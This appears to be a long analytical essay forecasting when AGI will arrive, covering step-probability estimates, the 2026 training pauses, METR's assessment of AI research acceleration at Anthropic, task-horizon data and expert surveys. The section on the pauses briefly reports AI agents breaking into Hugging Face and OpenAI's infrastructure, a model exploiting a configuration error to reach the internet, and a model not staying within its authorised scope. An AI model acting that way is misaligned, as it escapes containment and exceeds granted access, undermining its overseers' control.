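Halving each step's chance of failure makes the final probability thirty times higher, even though the ten probabilities then range from 58% to 97.5% and none looks extreme. The original 0.4% is therefore far less certain than its precision suggests. But the fallacy can't explain the whole gap between Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate and the views of people who expect AGI within a few years. For even a 50% chance, the ten steps have to average about 93%, so an optimist needs positive reasons to think most of them are nearly certain or unnecessary.

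One such reason is that the timing of one step affects how much time is left for later ones. If researchers find the algorithms in 2028, they have fifteen years left to make AGI cheap and build robots for it, compared with two years if they find them in 2041. A single conditional probability averages over all these cases, so it is too low for anyone who has come to expect the algorithms early. Success at one step can also make another easier, because an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation makes AGI cheaper to run and reduces the number of chips it needs.

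### How the steps have fared since 2023

Events have supported the first step most. By November 2026 the AI Futures forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slowed development much, which would be hard to reconcile with a 40% chance that nobody has the algorithms by 2043. The evidence on learning is mixed. Reinforcement learning has succeeded in programming but still struggles with slow feedback from the real world, the reason Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for doubt.

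Raising both of these steps to 90% only moves the product from 0.4% to 1.3%. If the chance of getting running costs below $25 an hour also rises, from 16% to 80%, the product becomes 6.7%. It is still low because of the probabilities for robots, chips and the five interruptions. A forecast of TED-AI can leave out the robot step.

The absence of a derailing war, pandemic or depression since 2023 is weak evidence about the next two decades. If the 62% chance of an interruption is spread evenly over twenty years, the risk is about 5% a year, which leaves an 84% chance of no interruption in the first three and a half years.

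Regulation has become harder to judge. On 12 September 2026 the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Four days later, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed the obstacles to a slowdown as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. In 2023 a forecaster might have expected governments to want restrictions and companies to resist them, but by late 2026 the situation in the United States was closer to the reverse.

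The step on delays caused by AI itself has been tested most directly. Such delays had an estimated 10% chance of derailing progress, one of the lowest on the list. In 2026, AI systems did cause delays at the leading companies, but these lasted only weeks, far too short to push AGI past 2043, so they don't contradict the estimate.

### The pauses of 2026

The first delays came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended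 to release. Its largest planned run and much of the work on its next model, Astra, were still on hold. OpenAI later stressed that the pause had not halted all research. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

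OpenAI's next pause was wider and covered training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this on 23 October and said it had also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

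During this pause, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a model from the public does not necessarily slow research, since the company may still be able to use it internally, but it can reduce the revenue that funds the next model.

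Anthropic's delay was the longest of those with a stated length. On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel to his September essay on slowing down (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

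| Company | What stopped | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Announced 18 August | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | November to January | At least 6 weeks |

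In early December 2026, OpenAI's training was running again and Anthropic's new pretraining date was still about a month away.

Outsiders can't check these dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the planned start date for pretraining and only it will know the actual one. Anthropic had already told investors about a postponement of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The blogger concedes that false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, and so believes that something was postponed. New products meanwhile kept coming out, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A forecaster who tracks released models would see no sign of the delay until well into 2027, when the postponed model was due or overdue.

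### From weeks to years

In his September essay, Amodei asked for an extra year or two. His company's delay is only six weeks, and OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days. If time horizons double every four months, losing six weeks of progress makes them about 21% shorter than they would have been. The real loss is probably smaller, because a company can continue its experiments and improve its existing models while pretraining is paused.

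The delay from a pause at one company is also limited to roughly that company's lead over its closest rival. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader stops for a year and its closest rival is three months behind, the rival reaches a given milestone about three months later than the leader would have. By the same reasoning, a pause by every American company would delay arrival by at most six to twelve months unless China slowed down too. The delay could be longer if the followers depend on copying the leader. Still, on Amodei's figures, a delay of one to two years would probably require an agreement that includes China.

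Competition discourages even the shorter pauses. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, and that it has called for common standards so that companies which take longer over safety don't lose out. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure because it tries to lead by example, which requires staying near the front, and its presence there pushes others to go faster.

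Some of the new safety measures could slow research for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If it covered everything, the company could do about a sixth less work with the same chips. At fourfold annual growth, new chips make up for that in seven weeks, so permanent monitoring would delay research about as much as a single seven-week pause. A reader of StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety, which may matter more than the six weeks.

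Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new model every four months, a 90-day rule would keep its newest model out of that research for about three of every four months. Researchers could still use the previous model, so how much the rule slowed progress would depend on how much better each new model was. If AI was speeding up its own development as much as METR's report on Anthropic suggested, the rule would slow progress more than any of the pauses in 2026.

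### A war over Taiwan or a collapse in investment

A company that pauses training keeps receiving new chips, so it can make up part of the lost time when it starts again. A war over Taiwan, however, would cut off the supply of chips, because the chipmaker TSMC has most of its advanced factories there.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 30% chance that war derails AGI by 2043, with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as the leading example, but the length of the delay cannot be derived from that probability. A rough estimate can start from the time needed to replace an advanced chip factory, which Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho put at four or five years. Chips already in data centres would keep working, and the leading companies could buy or rent more of them from others. OpenAI and Anthropic together had at most about 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking over all the rest would increase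 their supply fivefold. At their recent rate of growth, they would use that up in about fourteen months, then have to wait another three or four years for new factories.

This is closer to an upper estimate for the loss of Taiwan's factories alone, since the calculation leaves out advanced factories elsewhere, including TSMC's own in Arizona. A blockade that ended after six months with the factories undamaged might cause a delay of six months or less. A wider war could last longer and divert money, power and engineers from AI, but it could also persuade governments to spend heavily on AI for military use.

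Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only a 5% chance that a severe depression derails AGI. But investors could abandon AI without a depression, for example if companies earned much less than the revenue they had borrowed against, so the total chance of a funding collapse should be higher.

The effect on progress is easier to estimate. Suppose a crash halves spending at a company whose compute has been tripling every year. If spending stays at that level for three years, and each dollar buys 30% more compute each year, the company's compute still grows 2.7-fold, which used to take eleven months. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the company loses a little over two years. AI that does much of the research itself could recover part of that time.

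On these estimates, a war or a crash could cause a delay as long as the one Amodei asked for, or longer, but it would come at a bad time for safety work, because safety research would compete for the same scarce chips and money.

### Forecasts with and without interruptions

The AI Futures Project leaves deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts, so a forecaster who includes them can agree with the group on every technical question and still predict an arrival date years later.

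The table uses invented numbers to compare three forecasters who all give the technology the same chances of arriving if nothing interferes. One ignores interruptions, and the other two see a 20% and a 40% chance of an interruption that begins before the technology arrives and delays it by five years.

| Chance of arrival by the end of | No interruption | 20% chance of a five-year delay | 40% chance of a five-year delay |
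|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 2028 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 2029 | 60% | 48% | 36% |
| 2030 | 70% | 56% | 42% |
| 2031 | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| 2032 | 80% | 69% | 58% |
| **Median** | **end of 2028** | **March 2030** | **May 2032** |

The medians span almost three and a half years. A reader can find out whether such forecasters disagree about AI or about politics only by asking each of them what would happen if nobody interfered.

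The table applies the same chance of interruption to early and late arrivals, which is too simple. A war is less likely to interrupt AI development that needs two years than development that needs twenty. At the steady 5% a year implied by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the chance of a derailing interruption is 9% over two years, 22% over five and 39% over ten. Wars and depressions therefore raise the probability of a very late arrival more than they lower the probability of a very early one. Regulation and pauses may instead have more effect on the probability of a very early arrival if rapid progress provokes them, as the companies' calls for a slower pace in 2026 suggest it might.

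The length of an interruption can have little effect on the median. In the 20% column, five-year and ten-year delays both give a median of March 2030, because none of the delayed cases has arrived by then. The extra five years affect only the late tail.

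## Measurements of whether progress is slowing

By the end of November 2026, there was direct evidence about the pace of AI progress from inside three leading companies. At Anthropic, METR found that models were improving about twice as fast as before. Data from OpenAI and Google showed that in everyday research, AI could reliably complete only short tasks, and at OpenAI the length of these tasks was growing much more slowly than forecasts implied. These findings are compatible because they measure different things.

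### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of the pace of progress inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

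The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, the company had made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two years.

METR's overall judgment also draws on the interviews and other internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This judgment applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that are easy to grade. The statistical interval accounts for noise in the scores but assumes the method is right. When METR tried other reasonable methods,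 its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. None showed a slowdown, though 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from no change.

METR was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches the figure that led the AI Futures forecasters to move their dates earlier.

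AI contributed mostly by assisting human researchers. It could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training on its own, although some researchers saw early signs that this might change.

### A slow start or a fast finish

The speed-up is the ratio of later to earlier rates of progress, so unusually slow early progress raises it as much as fast later progress. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said the difference might be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

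Ramez Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. Suppose the best score in the industry rises by 15 points a year, and a company that starts 10 points behind draws level within a year. Its own score rises by 25 points, about 1.7 times the industry's rate, even though the industry has not sped up. After catching up, the company's progress would slow to the industry's rate.

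Benjamin Todd had urged caution for similar reasons earlier in the year, after Anthropic released Mythos, a much more capable model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he argued that it was too early to call an acceleration because Mythos was a single data point, and Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute that it could not keep increasing. METR's findings on compute make that explanation less likely, and its data include several newer models.

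Some of those models had not been released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration with Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate was higher because it added newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on the blog thezvi that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, without a lasting change in pace. Outsiders who rely on public releases would be just as late to notice a slowdown.

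Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, those using its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because making individuals faster does not speed up a company as much.

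There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Output figures can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of their productivity gain.

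Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests testing a claimed fourfold gain by asking whether the company would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as programming. According to the post, it was very unlikely that AI was helping Anthropic that much.

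### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached a conclusion.

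Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public was given the conclusion without the evidence. He compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

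METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

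Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the day METR published its findings. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

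Readers have to treat much of METR's report as expert testimony. METR admits that the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret what they saw. However, according to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that the researchers' expectations biased their findings.

### Short tasks at OpenAI and Google

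Naam thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to the work that matters most, improving AI itself. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly data for January to July on how often its AI systems succeeded at real research tasks of different lengths. It extended the series in November and revised its method. Google published similar data for a single period.

From these data, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for failures the AI did not cause, such as those due to ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index are roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

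Part of this gap was expected, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, only a factor of three or four remains unexplained.

If real-world horizons were growing as fast as benchmark ones, even the whole 41-fold gap would cause a delay of only about 21 months, which is a little over five doublings at one every four months. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, which matters more for the late tail. The table shows how long it would take to get from 16 minutes to a work-month of 167 hours at three assumed growth rates.

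| Time per doubling | Time to reach a work-month |
|---|---|
| 4 months | about 3 years |
| 8 months | about 6 years |
| 12 months | about 9 years |

The evidence for slow growth comes from one company over a few months, and even the faster trend would have produced only about one doubling in that time. The mix of tasks may also have changed. If researchers give AI harder work as it improves, its success rate can stay flat while its ability rises. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks may not resemble the work researchers give AI.

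### How AI can speed up research without finishing long tasks

AI could double the pace of research without being able to work alone for days. Suppose short tasks take up 60% of a researcher's time, and AI cuts the time for these to a sixth. The short tasks now take 10% of the original time and everything else still takes 40%, so the researcher finishes in half the time. AI that is reliable only on 16-minute tasks could provide this speedup if researchers can divide enough of their work into pieces that short.

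Longer tasks can also be worth delegating even if AI often fails at them. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, AI has a 50% chance of completing it, and checking the result takes half an hour. On average, a person who delegates it spends half an hour checking and two hours doing the work themselves when the AI fails, which saves an hour and a half. This task would still not count towards an 80% time horizon.

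Measured horizons depend heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If the ratio were similar for OpenAI's real tasks, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of nearly three hours.

METR's estimate also covers the kind of work on which AI improves most easily. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or language model can grade. AI could then be improving twice as fast on those tasks but much more slowly on messy ones. But METR also saw evidence that its index had sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects.

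METR's findings are therefore most directly relevant to forecasts of the Automated Coder, and Naam's to forecasts of milestones that require broader judgment, such as TED-AI. A forecaster who accepts both might move the Automated Coder date earlier and keep a long tail of late dates for the broader milestones.

The cause of the speed-up is still disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it, though they leave open how much AI contributed. METR firmly rules out only training compute as the cause, so extra staff, data or experiments could still have contributed. Anthropic has not published data comparable to OpenAI's on everyday tasks, so outsiders can't check whether its AI handles longer ones.

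### The industry trend and the ceiling on time horizons

Across the industry, progress looked fast but fairly steady. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Naam, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would therefore double about every 4.3 months, close to the rate the AI Futures forecasters were using. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a clear acceleration around April 2024, after which scores rose about 90% faster.

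Time horizon has become less useful for detecting a change in the pace of progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours might both complete almost every task in the test. If the horizon doubles every four months, those models are about 13 months of progress apart, so a year-long slowdown or speed-up in this range could go unnoticed.

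Below the ceiling, equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that a 30-minute task was only slightly harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An 80% horizon can rise quickly through the easy range and then more slowly, even if the underlying ability improves at a constant rate.

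The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people's successful attempts, but some tasks had few attempts or none that succeeded. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that allowing for this changes doubling times by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at the current rate. The doubling time could still be biased if METR assigned stronger programmers to harder tasks, because the times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others.

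### Whether the speed-up will keep growing

A pace of progress that keeps rising would bring forecast dates forward much more than a single doubling would. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. It also saw a significant risk of further acceleration.

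Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose from at least 1.5 in its Opus 5.5 system card in September to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's report. At least the last increase came partly from including more models, so these estimates alone don't show that the speed-up grew.

Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on how much research speeds up when researchers become more productive, and on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Suppose the pace of progress rises as a fixed power, k, of researchers' productivity:

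pace = productivityᵏ

If AI had really made researchers 12 times as productive and the pace 1.7 times as fast, k would be about 0.21. Another doubling of productivity would then raise the pace by only 16%. If the true productivity gain was threefold, k would be about 0.48, and another doubling would raise the pace by 40%.

Suppose productivity doubles every year, but improvements get harder to find, which alone would cut the pace of progress by 20% a year. The pace then falls by about 7% a year in the first case and rises by about 12% in the second, because each gain in productivity has more effect in the second case. The staff's 12-fold estimate, if accurate, would therefore be evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. METR measured the speed-up at roughly one level of AI ability, and telling these cases apart would take reliable measurements of both pace and productivity at several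 levels.

### Updating on a fast year

In this example of how a forecaster might use these measurements, all the probabilities are illustrative. The forecaster begins with a 20% chance that progress is slowing, 50% that it is steady and 30% that it is accelerating.

| Progress is | Prior | Likelihood of METR's finding of about twice the old pace | After METR's finding | Likelihood of slow growth in OpenAI's tasks | After both |
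|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 20% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.5 | 9% |
| Steady | 50% | 0.2 | 38% | 0.3 | 52% |
| Accelerating | 30% | 0.5 | 58% | 0.15 | 39% |

In the first update, Bayes's rule gives products of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.15, which rescale to roughly 4%, 38% and 58%. METR's finding makes a slowdown very unlikely because the forecaster thinks a slowing company would rarely appear to be going twice as fast. The OpenAI data then make "steady" the most probable description again. The second update assumes that the two findings are independent evidence about one trend, which is questionable if progress on gradable tasks is diverging from progress on messy ones.

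Doubt about the index also weakens the first update. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the index no longer tracks useful research ability. If it doesn't, it would show a doubled pace 30% of the time, whatever the true trend. METR's finding then lowers the chance of a slowdown from 20% to only 11%, rather than to 4%.

### Obstacles that begin in the 2030s

These measurements provide little evidence about an obstacle that has not begun. A doubled pace in 2026 is about as likely whether or not researchers will run out of ideas in 2032, so the finding gives little reason to change the probability that they will. It does make AI more likely to reach the milestone before that obstacle can matter.

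Suppose, for illustration, that the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving before 2030 if progress is slowing, 40% if it is steady and 70% if it is accelerating. Suppose also that if it has not arrived by then, a new obstacle has a 25% chance of delaying it during the 2030s.

| | Before METR's finding | After METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is slowing now | 20% | 4% |
| The milestone has not arrived before 2030 | 57% | 44% |
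| A new obstacle delays it in the 2030s | 14% | 11% |

The chance of a slowdown now falls by about four-fifths, while the chance of a delay in the 2030s falls by less than a quarter. The smaller fall comes entirely from cases in which the milestone arrives early. If the milestone still hasn't arrived in 2030, the chance of meeting the obstacle is 25%, as it was before METR's finding.

The effect of some later obstacles does depend on the present pace. A shortage of chip factories would begin around a particular date, so faster progress before then would leave less for it to delay. If the shortage began at the end of 2029 and progress stayed at twice the old pace, the three years before it would bring as much progress as six years at the old pace. Other limits depend on how much progress has already taken place. If AI companies run out of gradable tasks that still teach their models something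 new, they will run out sooner at the faster pace, so a fast 2026 could make a slowdown in the early 2030s more likely.

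## Expert surveys, and how forecasts have fared

Measurements of the current pace of AI progress leave most questions about the 2030s open, so forecasters also look at what other informed people expect. Those people's dates for transformative AI differ by decades, and nobody can check them until it arrives. But many of the same people have also made short-term predictions, and enough of these can now be checked to show which way their predictions tend to err.

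### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel between 20 April and 11 May that included AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records of predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A system counts as AGI only if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

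These dates look earlier than the experts' overall view because they assume arrival before 2100. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance of arrival before 2100 gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is about 2057, and the remaining 20% covers arrival after 2100 or never.

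The question measures agreement among panelists as well as AI's ability. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 might think convincing half the panel will take several more years. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of wording before. It revised an earlier report that had presented answers to one question as the probability of a scenario, when panelists had been predicting what other panelists would say.

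AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It asks about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. They appear in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

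| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the two dates is hard to justify. In VentureBeat's account of the 2023 survey, an occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, attributes the later date to the time companies need to deploy the technology, but the definition covers only what machines can do. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers don't know why the gap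 is so large. Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded, in which case neither date is a settled opinion.

A smaller change in wording also affects forecasts. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. Sarma and colleagues say that this kind of difference in framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

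The survey's late tail is even less reliable than its median. To pool the answers, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three numbers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a chance that the event never happens. For people who gave answers for 10, 20 and 40 years from now, forecasts beyond year 40 are extrapolated from the fitted curve.

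AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. Like the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts, these dates therefore leave out many of the wars and other interruptions that could delay AI. Only 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 responded, and the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their staff now publish less at these venues.

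Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have moved much further. A graph in Ord's Forethought essay shows the average forecast of the time left until AGI falling from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. Sarma and colleagues report a similar shift even for questions that require the AI to control a robot. Anyone can join Metaculus, so the earlier dates could partly reflect a change in who makes the forecasts.

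The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, using a looser definition under which AGI had to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those in its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% thought it impossible. These are shares of a small group, so they can't be read as probabilities. A fifth of these researchers think AGI is already here, while the median expert on another panel expects agreement around 2050, so much of the difference must come from what they mean by AGI.

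Individual forecasts can be just as broad. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He reserves the remaining 25% mainly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything", which is a catch-all hypothesis, but also to leave room for informed people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology.

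### Ord's argument from disagreement

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues for a broad distribution over arrival dates, partly because smart, informed people still disagree after years of looking at the evidence. If two of them are equally well placed to judge, each will be the more accurate about half the time, so someone who rules out the other's dates is claiming to be right far more often than that. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

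His second reason is that most of the experts are unsure themselves. Epoch AI collected leading forecasts of transformative AI in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil also gave forecasts in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their forecasts overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable choice.

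Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from three to 100 years after March 2026, or from about 2029 to 2126. His median is 2038, so the interval extends nine years before it and 88 years after it. He gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years.

More information would probably not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. This supports Ord's view that the evidence is too weak to settle when transformative AI will arrive. It also suggests that the experts start from different assumptions, which more data on current systems may not change for years.

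### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

The way a forecaster combines two opinions greatly affects the tails. In this invented example, A expects AI soon and B expects it much later.

| Chance of arrival by the end of | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 2028 | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| 2030 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 2035 | 76% | 10% | 43% |
| 2040 | 90% | 26% | 58% |
| 2050 | 96% | 50% | 73% |
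| 2090 | 100% | 90% | 95% |

The average has a median of early 2038 and an 80% interval from mid-2028 to about 2081. The interval starts almost as early as A's and ends almost as late as B's, because the average includes half of each forecaster's tail probability.

Averaging the dates loses much of this. The two 10th percentiles are the ends of 2027 and 2035, which average to the end of 2031. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a 29% chance of arrival by then, almost three times the 10% implied by averaging the dates. The two 90th percentiles average to the end of 2065, but the averaged probabilities give a 19% chance of a later arrival, rather than 10%. Someone who averages forecasts of 2030 and 2050 and plans for 2040 is preparing for a date that neither forecaster thought especially likely.

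### How much to defer

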